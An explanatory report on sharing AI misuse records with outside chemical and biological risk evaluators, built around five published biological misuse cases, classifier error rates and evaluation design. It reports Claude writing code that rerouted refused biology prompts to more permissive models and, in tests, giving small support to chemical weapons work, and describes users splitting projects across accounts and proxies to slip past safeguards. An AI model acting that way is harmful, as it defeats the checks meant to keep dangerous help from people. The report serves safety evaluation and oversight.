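# Sharing real misuse data with outside evaluators of chemical and biological risk from AI

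## What is misuse data, and which outside evaluators might use it?

Companies that run large AI models keep records of how people use them. Some of these records show people trying to use the models to cause harm, and the most serious involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Misuse data means a developer's records of these attempts, including raw conversations, written case reports and counts.

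Developers also test their models for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders do part of that testing. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that designs or runs tests of a model's dangerous capabilities or its safeguards. The developer can see what people actually attempt, but an external evaluator mostly has to imagine it, drawing on old weapons programmes, published research and interviews with experts.

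In August 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, set out rules for a group of biological evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) allows members to discuss only information that is already lawfully public. They may not exchange exact prompts, unpublished evaluation data or ways round a model's safeguards. A month later Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described five cases of possible biological misuse in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence before, and that AI providers have a view of real-world use that even governments lack. Anthropic has an interest in describing its position that way, but the claim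 is consistent with NTI's rules, which allow some of the field's main test designers to discuss only public material with each other.

A misuse attempt is a use of a model that its developer judges to be aimed at serious harm or able to support it, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The user need not intend harm. Anthropic wrote that the people in its five cases are working scientists and that it does not claim they intended harm. Their work was dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results or methods could also be used to cause harm.

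### The path of a record

In May 2026 someone asked Claude to help write a grant application describing gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research makes genetic changes that give an organism new or stronger properties. A safeguard classifier, which automatically flags or blocks requests or answers it scores as dangerous, stopped the request.

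At that point the record was a flagged piece of text. Anthropic's initial review also found that the application presented the researchers as civilians, although the work was to take place at a military research institute. This led the company to open a threat investigation, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange tied to the request. The investigators found that the request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Part of the platform's traffic ran through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no content, so there were probably no conversations to read for that part.

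When the investigation closed later in May, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and passed its findings to government authorities and the other affected AI labs. The operator returned within days, and the file kept growing. In September, Anthropic published the case, leaving out the technical details and the names of the institutions and countries.

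Other records go through much the same process. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the stages as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a similar process in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. Monitors block a response that looks unsafe, automated review follows, and human reviewers step in when needed. The company may then suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Few records go through every stage. OpenAI reserves in-depth investigation for "a limited subset of cases", according to its *Our commitment to community safety*, which covers violence in general. Anthropic says it published its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical.

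Some records begin with a lead from Anthropic's enforcement staff, intelligence partners or public sources rather than a blocked request. In the third of Anthropic's biological cases, a grant application on orthopoxviruses (the family that includes smallpox), the classifier let the work through. In the fourth and fifth, on venoms and toxins, it hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on novel compounds. An evaluator who received only the requests the classifier blocked would have seen little or nothing of three of the five cases.

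### The forms the data can take

A developer can hand over a record like the chikungunya one in several forms, and an evaluator can do different work with each.

Raw conversations are the most revealing form of misuse data because they contain the full exchange in order, often with details of the account behind it. Anthropic's second biological case, a researcher planning experiments on avian influenza, ran to thousands of messages over several weeks. An evaluator with that text could see which tasks the researcher brought to the model, where the work got stuck and whether the model's answers were any good. Some misuse is visible only in the full sequence. For example, one group in Anthropic's conventional-weapons cases split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Raw text is also the hardest form to release, since it mixes private information with any dangerous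 knowledge the user or the model supplied.

Redacted conversations leave out names, institutions and technical details. An evaluator can still see how long the project ran, the order of the requests, and whether the model edited prose or planned experiments, but cannot check whether the model's help was correct. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude gave the influenza researcher limited and mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. An outside evaluator would need the technical content to dispute that judgment.

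The next type of misuse data is prompts that defeated safeguards, commonly known as jailbreaks. An evaluator can use one to test whether another model has the same weakness or whether a repair worked. A prompt on its own contains little information about who used it or what they wanted, so it ranks below a conversation, although a stranger could put it to use much faster.

An actor profile describes the person or group and leaves out what they typed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six headings for a profile: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Anthropic has done something comparable for hackers. It summarised the activity of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and mapped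 the accounts onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration and no longer in technical skill. A similar finding for biology would help an evaluator decide whom a test should imitate. But Anthropic acknowledges that it included only banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. People who left little trace are therefore probably under-represented.

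Case reports are narratives written by the developer, and they are the form of misuse data that outsiders can most easily read. OpenAI had been publishing them for two years when it observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different parts of the job. A case report gives an evaluator a realistic scenario and the developer's opinion of how much the model helped, but usually no way to check that opinion.

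Counts are the least revealing kind of misuse data. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Numbers like this can help an evaluator judge whether a scenario is common or rare, but only if it is clear what was counted. Most of these efforts were ordinary civilian science, so 35 is not a count of misuse attempts.

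### What the tests assume

Every CBRN evaluation rests on a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model could help. According to NTI, a test result supports a conclusion about risk only if the threat model names the actor, the setting and the pathway to harm, and there is evidence that the tested ability would ease a bottleneck on that pathway or make the harm worse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, divides the biological pathway into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. Evaluators use three main methods to probe this pathway.

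A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, that lets an evaluator compare models. One virology benchmark has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written by doctoral-level virologists. Benchmarks are relatively cheap for the field. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the non-profit test designer SecureBio, puts the cost of building one at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a large trial with human subjects. The threat model behind a benchmark usually has little detail. It assumes that a lack of knowledge is what holds an attacker back, and often doesn't describe the attacker. If the real obstacle is materials or hands-on skill, a high score is weak evidence of danger. A low score can help rule out a danger, but only if the evaluator drew out the model's full ability and the test was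 sensitive to the ability in question.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary. They question the model over many turns, follow up on its answers and look for ways past its safeguards, which makes the method better than a benchmark at finding risks nobody had listed. The role the expert plays defines the threat model, which covers how much the imagined adversary knows, what tools they have and how long they will persist. Zhang notes that the results depend heavily on which experts take part and what resources they receive. A virologist who plays a novice also has to set aside her own knowledge, and real novices may make mistakes that do not occur to her.

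An uplift study measures how much more people can do with a model than with the other resources available to them. The usual design gives one group access to a model and another only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compares the two. In one study, which Zhang describes, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley reported in March 2026 that novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. The volunteers stand in for the attacker, so whom a study recruits determines which threat it tests. None of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases resembles a novice, and SecureBio warns that a study showing uplift in novices may not persuade an official who worries about people with some training.

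Developers are vague about which threat actors they fear. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies that twelve developers had published as of April 2026. Some policies used phrases such as "low to medium resourced actors" without defining the boundary between low and medium, and four described no CBRN actor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, asks developers to state the threat model behind each test. That would make their assumptions visible, but developers could still be wrong about who actually tries to misuse their models.

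SecureBio's ranking of evidence on AI and biological risk puts theoretical arguments at the bottom, followed by evaluations and uplift studies, with incidents and near-misses at the top. Misuse data doesn't fit neatly into this ranking. Unlike benchmark results, it comes from real people, but most records document neither an attack nor a near-miss. It also lacks a control group to show what the same person would have managed without the model.

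### Who the outside evaluators are

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models before and after release. In 2024, the UK institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model. Government institutes are the most natural recipients of sensitive material. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers keep dangerous details out of public reports and give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute.

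Much of the test design happens outside government, at organizations such as SecureBio, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company whose customers include AI developers. Industry money supports some of the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and a large laboratory uplift study, which the Forum funds together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. These designers could use misuse data most directly because they write the questions and recruit the volunteers, but they lack a government's secrecy rules and legal powers.

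Academics contribute methods and criticism, but they need to publish, which is difficult when the records are confidential. Zhang, then a master's student at Tsinghua University, drew his six headings from published work on terrorism, biosecurity and hacking.

Auditors have the narrower job of checking whether a developer's claims are true, for instance whether a classifier blocks what the company says it blocks. For that, a representative sample of real traffic may be more useful than any number of striking cases. Auditors are in a weak position at present because, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, companies often define the scope of outside testing themselves and nothing obliges them to act on the findings.

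### Sharing, reporting and response

A developer that wants to pass on a misuse record also has to know which kind of activity that is. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge in several directions between organisations. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after a defined event, usually required by law or agreement. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

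The distinction depends on the meaning of "incident", which here is an event that meets a reporting threshold, usually set by law or agreement. Most misuse attempts do not meet such a threshold. When a classifier stops a grant application, nobody has been harmed and the model has released no information, so there may be no incident to report. The record can still help show who is attempting misuse and what they want. The Frontier Model Forum places near-misses, false positives and early warning signs of this sort in voluntary channels, such as the sharing agreement its members signed in March 2025.

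The chikungunya case includes two of the three activities. Anthropic's bans and its work against the relay networks count as response. Its messages to other labs and governments appear to be sharing, since the company mentions no legal duty to send them. A blocked request can be more urgent. If it points to an imminent attack, OpenAI's policy is to notify the police. Reporting laws may also set different thresholds.

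The Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report. Its members would bear such duties, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of an incident, but the incentive it describes is real. Treating a blocked attempt as a matter for voluntary sharing also has a drawback for outside evaluators, because the developer then decides whether anyone else learns of it.

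## What do the known misuse attempts show, and how reliable are the records?

Much of what outsiders know about attempts to misuse AI in biology comes from the five cases Anthropic published in September 2026. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said nobody in these cases announced a wish to build a weapon and kill people, according to Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The users were scientists, or services that sold scientists access to Claude. They mostly wanted help with ordinary research work, such as grant applications, study designs and progress reports.

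### The five biological cases

The chikungunya request, which Anthropic's classifier blocked in May 2026, concerned a proposal to look for mutations that would help the virus spread and escape the immune system. The platform behind the request was already sending a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse, and after the bans its developer directed biology prompts to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic also found Claude editing the group's research outputs, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains, and inferred that the group had gone beyond writing a proposal. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which other model received the refused requests or whether that model answered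 them.

The influenza researcher worked outside the United States, in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and reached Claude through American servers and an anonymous email account. The researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs. The work was at a very early stage, although the group probably had physical access to virus samples. All the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that neither model could do expert-level biology, which is one reason it rated the uplift as limited.

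Opus 5, a much stronger model, did far more for the orthopoxvirus application. It drafted the whole document in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The applicant appeared to belong to a state-associated infectious disease laboratory and was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. Together, these customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through one account within days. The project aimed to confirm that deleting a particular gene weakens the virus in mice. This aim appears protective, but someone else could learn from the same result which gene to keep.

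The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One built a catalogue of venom peptides (short chains of amino acids) and software that generated improved versions, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the peptides derive from export-controlled toxins and act on targets that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in the programme's quarterly reports. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026, citing evasion of its regional restrictions, so it did not need to decide whether the biology itself was acceptable.

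None of the five users worked with Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model classes, so the cases are weak evidence about what a determined scientist could get from today's best systems.

Anthropic is also much clearer about how it found some cases than others. A blocked request started the chikungunya investigation. In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies also used by a network of accounts it had already banned. It does not say what first alerted it to the other three cases. An evaluator would want to know this to judge whether a similar project would be detected the same way again or whether the company was lucky.

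### What Anthropic could not establish

The biggest gap in the records is what the researchers intended. Klein told Volz that Anthropic does not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, although he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, the company suspected in each of the five cases that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a restricted country, or had deliberately hidden their identity and location. The company found no concrete instance of a scientist pursuing an outright harmful purpose.

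More conversations might not have revealed the purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to produce biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the overall goal. If they had used a chatbot, even complete and honest transcripts would have looked like basic or defensive science.

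In some of Anthropic's conventional-weapons cases, the conversations showed that the user was really building a weapon. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and came back within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. None of the five biological cases has evidence nearly as strong. The physical evidence in them is limited to probable access to virus samples in the influenza case and some written-up research in the chikungunya case.

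### Why experts disagree about the cases

Two former American officials who read Anthropic's report before its release went further than the company in describing the cases. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the cases as real-world support for the fear that bad actors are covertly using AI to build dangerous pathogens. Anthropic wrote that it takes the cases as evidence that significant dual-use research has links to "state actors of concern" who routinely get round its access controls, but not as evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude.

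Other experts saw little beyond ordinary science. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens in the cases already circulate somewhere in the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious on its own. He added that the American military also pays for research on infectious diseases. He would judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic may have some of that information, but it withheld the names others would need to look it up.

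Virologists were similarly unimpressed. Simon Wain-Hobson, who takes the opposite view to most of them in *Anthropic Park*, collected their reactions from the press in a later essay. Kristian Andersen had told the journal Science that the work was just basic research. Marc Eloit, formerly of the Institut Pasteur in Paris, had seen no example of work that a scientist could not have done without AI, though he accepted that AI makes the methods accessible to more people. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy of Stanford University thought that current chatbots do not greatly change the threat, but that models specialised in biology might.

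Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the users' secrecy. Wain-Hobson thought that people who hide their identity and return after a ban have a hidden agenda, and that conscientious researchers do not behave like that. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the users could have been legitimate researchers who wanted the same help that their American and European colleagues get. Koblentz thought either explanation was possible.

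The anonymous specialist has the better argument about hidden locations. Anthropic does not serve these countries, so a scientist there has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. A hidden location therefore doesn't help distinguish between the two. Hiding the content of the work is more informative, because a vaccine researcher has less reason to do it. This makes the instruction to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports more suspicious than the disguised logins. Even so, that instruction could have an innocent explanation, such as protecting unpublished results or avoiding a classifier that blocks legitimate work.

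The cases cannot settle Eloit's objection, which concerns uplift. Nobody knows how long the orthopoxvirus application would have taken its author without Opus 5, or whether it would have been worse. Anthropic's own staff judged that the influenza researcher received limited help, but they had no comparison group.

### What other records exist?

Anthropic says it is the first company to publish evidence of this kind. If this is correct, neither OpenAI nor Google had publicly described suspected biological weapons work on its own platform before September 2026. The claim does not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which are also not among the seven areas of harm in Anthropic's report, although toxins are close to chemical weapons in their effects. People may still have attempted misuse in areas the report leaves out.

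Wain-Hobson quotes a BBC article in which Google described a person who had tried to get Gemini, its AI model, to write a complete technical guide to making weaponised biological agents. Unlike Anthropic's scientists, this user stated the purpose openly. The quoted passage omits who the person was, how skilled they were and how Gemini answered, so an evaluator could learn little from it except that people make such requests.

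OpenAI's reports on malicious use go back further than Anthropic's biological cases. However, their observations about how threat actors combine tools concern misuse in general, so they are little help for designing a biological test.

Court records would be better evidence of intent than any company's report, because prosecutors have to prove what a defendant meant to do and the defence can challenge the chat logs. Anthropic mentions no arrest or prosecution in any of its five cases. Neither side in the argument over those cases has cited a court case in which someone used a chatbot to plan a chemical or biological attack.

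Several widely reported examples are test results rather than misuse data. In April 2026 the New York Times published conversations in which chatbots gave dangerous information about biological weapons to scientists who were probing the models. Some of the conversations came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of the article. The best-known chemical example comes from tests by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of support to chemical weapons development, as described in Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Results like these show how a model responds to dangerous requests, but not who makes such requests in real life.

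### Why most flags are false alarms

The five cases came from long investigations. Most misuse data is much rawer and much harder to interpret, as a simple invented example shows.

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a model and 10 of those conversations are malicious. A filter catches 9 of the 10, but it also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 of the others, or about 10,000 conversations.

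| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,990 | 9,999,990 |
| Total | about 10,009 | about 9,989,991 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 1 flag in 1,100 is genuine, because misuse is so rare. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged conversation would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to find the nine malicious ones. For even half of the flags to be genuine, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one in every 1.1 million harmless conversations.

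Developers can reduce false alarms considerably. Lena Park reported on the news site Forkast that Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for Fable 5 in August 2026 and cut its interventions on harmless queries by roughly 85 per cent. The same reduction in the invented example would leave about 1,500 false alarms alongside the 9 genuine flags, provided the filter still caught all nine. About 1 flag in 170 would be genuine.

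Investigation helps more. Suppose investigators check account details, payment records and earlier conversations. They correctly dismiss 99 of every 100 harmless users behind the original 10,000 false alarms, and mistakenly dismiss one of the nine malicious users. That leaves 8 malicious conversations among about 108. Even after this very good second check, more than nine in ten of the remaining suspects are innocent, and some may be scientists whose careers would suffer if their names got out.

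The filter missed the tenth malicious conversation, and misses like this are harder to estimate than false alarms. A developer can estimate false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations. But if it read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the one the filter missed. It can also test the filter on prompts written by its own staff, but the result then depends on whether the staff have correctly guessed how real users behave. External evaluators face the same difficulty.

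The example is also easier than real life because it assumes that somebody knows which ten conversations are malicious. Anthropic investigated its five cases at length and still could not tell which were malicious. A developer that reports how accurately its filter finds malicious users therefore has to explain how it decided who was malicious.

### Who is missing from the records?

Published cases have gone through further selection, and each step removes a different group of people.

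Detection depends on what a developer is looking for, so a classifier meant for novices mostly missed the venom and toxin researchers. Users also split their work among companies. Once the chikungunya platform began sending refused prompts to a competitor, Anthropic could see the questions Claude would answer and the competitor could see the more sensitive ones, so neither company had a record of the whole project. Records are even less complete for services that keep no content.

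Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, since sophisticated ones take care to look harmless. A filter that relies on stated intent will therefore find the least competent people first, which skews the sample toward them. Anthropic's investigators tried to correct for this by looking at whole accounts and institutions, but that introduced another bias.

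The published cases are geographically biased. Anthropic's 30-day sweep covered activity it associated with hostile states' institutions, and the published users had all bypassed its regional restrictions. Someone in a permitted country could ask for the same help with the same virus from an ordinary account and give investigators fewer reasons to look. The cases are evidence that state-linked scientists from restricted countries use Claude for dual-use research, but they are not a basis for comparing those scientists with scientists elsewhere.

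Anthropic's five cases also include no novices, although many experts fear them most. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. About 70 per cent believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years, and they saw its main threat as lowering the barrier for less skilled actors. Anthropic's cases neither confirm nor undermine this view, because Anthropic chose to publish what was notable and novel, and a novice whose request the classifier blocks at once is a routine event.

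Companies also have reasons to prefer some accounts of misuse to others. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the report, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story. The report's conclusions favour access for verified users and the retention of customer data, both of which Anthropic would run itself. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims nobody can verify. The complaint is partly fair, because Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, which is different from checking the conversations behind it. But Anthropic included several facts that a company protecting its image might have left out, such as the operator's quick return after the ban and Claude's part in writing the code that steered prompts away from its own safeguards. Those admissions make the account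 more believable, though they don't show which cases the company left out.

Press coverage changed the cases further. Anthropic described most of its roughly 35 research efforts as ordinary civilian science, but McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all of them as potentially concerning. Gounder wrote that the orthopoxvirus project aimed to make the viruses better at evading immune defences, whereas Anthropic had described an explicit focus on weakening the viruses. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that the scientists had used the models to develop biological weapons. An evaluator who based a test on this coverage would be testing for a threat that Anthropic did not report.

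### What each kind of record can support

An evaluator could use raw flags to learn which harmless subjects trigger the filter and how much work it creates for reviewers. The flags are poor evidence about users, because almost all of them may be false alarms. They also can't show a trend in misuse unless the filter stayed the same. After a change like the August retraining, the number of flags would fall sharply even if just as many people were attempting misuse.

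Investigated cases can support claims about which tasks people bring to a model, how they respond to a refusal, and how they spread a project over accounts and companies. These claims about behaviour hold up even when the user's intent is unknown, since an evaluator can copy the sequence of requests in a test without knowing why someone made them. Claims about intent need evidence from outside the conversation, of the kind Koblentz listed. To say how common a behaviour is, an evaluator would also need to know how the developer chose what to investigate and how many suspicions it dismissed.

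A published case can show that something has happened at least once, which is enough to disprove an assumption such as that only novices will seek a model's help with dangerous biology. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, rank threats or show that misuse is growing. Anthropic has come closest to publishing a rate in its sweep of 35 research efforts, but it wrote only that "some" of them had notable dual-use potential. With the actual number, outsiders could at least have calculated a proportion for that one group of users over those 30 days.

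## How would real cases change a chemical or biological evaluation?

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), two researchers at the institute Epoch AI, assessed the evidence for such decisions in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They reviewed what eight AI companies had published and found no biological evaluations from four of them. They concluded that the existing tests were weak evidence that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, but that the tests did not rule it out, so they thought Anthropic's caution was largely justified.

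### What critics said in 2025 and what has changed

Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. By mid-2025 models had overtaken human experts on most public benchmarks. It was unclear what the high scores meant, because nobody knew how closely the questions resembled real laboratory work. In one benchmark, the designers put artificial errors into published protocols and asked the model to find them. Ho and Berg pointed out that an attacker could read the correct protocol instead.

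Uplift trials could be just as hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and the company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125 per cent. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100 per cent, no model could have crossed the threshold.

Companies also explained little about how they drew conclusions from their results. OpenAI's o3 model did well on one biological test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI still judged it below the high-risk threshold and did not explain which result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

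Ho and Berg thought that only physical trials could answer sceptics who see hands-on skill as the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues (2026) have since run a large one, giving 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory, with or without AI models from mid-2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which surveys such trials, reports that this one found no significant uplift on its main measure and a modest benefit on intermediate steps.

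Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, also ran their own trial, with criteria fixed in advance. The 527 participants, most of whom had a little relevant education, wrote attack plans in all four CBRN fields. One group had only internet search, and another had an unreleased model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved the model. The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developers then changed the model's training and filters, and in a retest it stayed below the thresholds.

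This study already used real cases. The team based the attackers' life histories on real types of offender, and used databases of past plots to set the threshold at which a plan was reliable enough to worry about. Of 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 23 led to actual use, so the threshold for biology was 26 per cent. The experts gave the model-assisted biological plans about a 7 per cent chance of delivering a weapon, well below that threshold. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots led to actual use, so the threshold there was 7 per cent, and the model-assisted plans scored 23 per cent.

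This method has the odd result that the radiological plans, which failed the threshold for biology, passed their own only because past radiological plotters had done so badly. One more success among the 42 plots would have raised the threshold by more than two percentage points. The plots helped the team set a threshold and write a character for the participants to play, but they could not show how such a person would use an AI model. Misuse data could add that information.

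### Who should the test imitate?

Zhang describes a threat actor under six headings, each divided into four or five levels, so that an evaluator has to choose a level instead of writing "moderately capable". He gives the example of a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone in a shared university laboratory for one to six months with less than $1,000. Because this person already knows the biology, Zhang would test whether a model helps with planning, and would recruit people with doctorates for the test rather than second-year undergraduates.

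Even this careful profile contains an inconsistency. Zhang places the graduate at the level of people who run their own AI models, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the level below. Nobody can say which level is right because the graduate is hypothetical, whereas an evaluator with a real account could look up the user's experience.

The published influenza case, for example, provides details for several of Zhang's headings, including prior knowledge, infrastructure and time horizon. An evaluator who wanted to imitate this researcher would recruit trained virologists, leave out any task about obtaining virus samples, and let participants bring an existing project instead of starting from scratch.

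Gupta and colleagues did the opposite and excluded people with medium or high skill. They argued that experts can already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. Including experts would not inflate it if the comparison group had the same expertise, because the difference between the groups would still be due to the model. Their better argument is that most companies' safety policies are about whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. But some policies are broader. Anthropic's also covers "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to Zhang's survey, and all five of the biological cases Anthropic has published involve scientists. A developer with a policy like that needs at least one trial with experts.

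### Tasks and conversations

Benchmarks tend to test knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. These may matter more for an attack than the paperwork and study design in Anthropic's cases, but they are only part of what users ask models to help with. A developer could sort its misuse records by type of task and tell evaluators the proportions without releasing the requests.

Real cases may include tasks that a virologist writing test questions would be unlikely to think of, such as writing the rerouting software that Claude helped with in the chikungunya case. In most of the hacking cases in the same report, Anthropic found that the AI system carried out or coordinated the operation itself rather than only answering questions. If people using AI for biology start to work this way too, an evaluator who relies on single questions will underestimate what they can do.

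Real conversations are also much longer than those in a typical trial. Participants in the Amazon study had one or two sessions of four to six hours and produced 6,829 conversations with 27,766 prompts and responses, or about four per conversation. The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Terrorist plots can take even longer, and in data Zhang cites on 272 American cases, half the plots took more than 95 days to prepare.

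Few volunteers will give up three months for a trial. Gupta and colleagues partly made up for this by telling graders not to mark down a brief plan if its author would probably have filled in the details with more time. Zhang suggests giving participants the solutions to the parts of the task that the imagined attacker would already have solved. Records of real misuse would help because they show which parts users had finished before they turned to the model and where they came back for more help.

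Evaluators could also split a project across accounts, as one of the groups in Anthropic's conventional-weapons cases did. A test could give a model the same project in one long conversation and then in ten short ones from separate accounts. If the safeguards stop only the long conversation, they have a weakness that single-session tests would miss. A harder version would let participants take refused requests to a competitor's model, as the chikungunya platform did. This would measure what the two models provide together, which neither company could measure alone.

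### The comparison group

The result of an uplift study depends as much on what the comparison group may use as on the model. Suppose people complete 30 per cent of a task with internet search, 50 per cent with search and an older AI model, and 60 per cent with search and a new one. The new model doubles performance compared with search alone, but improves on the older model by only a fifth. Someone assessing how much AI has changed the threat needs the first figure, and a company deciding whether to release the new model needs both.

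Gupta and colleagues compared their model with internet search, but many real users have more than that. The chikungunya platform already had a competitor's model as a backup, so a comparison with search alone would exaggerate what Claude added for the platform's customers. Records of what users already have would help evaluators choose a realistic baseline.

Real cases would also show whether people already have a plan when they come to the model. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one field the model's effects on new plans and on revised plans went in opposite directions, so a study that measures only one can mislead. The orthopoxvirus application, which Opus 5 drafted in full, is an example of a new plan.

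### Testing the safeguards

Misuse data is probably most useful for testing safeguards, because the user's intent and the usefulness of the answers matter less there. An evaluator can run a real sequence of requests through a safeguard classifier and see which message triggers it. Triggering at message 20 is very different from triggering at message 2,000, but a yes-or-no test would count both as successes. The evaluator would also need similar sequences from harmless projects, since otherwise a classifier that blocks all virology requests would get a perfect score.

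Anthropic says it used what it learned from its cases to strengthen its safeguards. A classifier may now catch one of those cases without being able to catch similar ones. Evaluators would therefore need cases that the developer has not yet used, or altered versions of the old ones.

### Why frequency cannot replace severity

Once evaluators know what people ask for, they may be tempted to weight a test to match. An invented example shows how this would affect a score. The test has four types of task, and the model's score is the share of tasks it completes.

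| Type of task | Model's score | Share of the test | Share of observed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 0.9 | 70% | 20% |
| Drafting documents | 0.5 | 10% | 30% |
| Planning and analysis | 0.4 | 10% | 40% |
| Solving practical problems | 0.3 | 10% | 10% |

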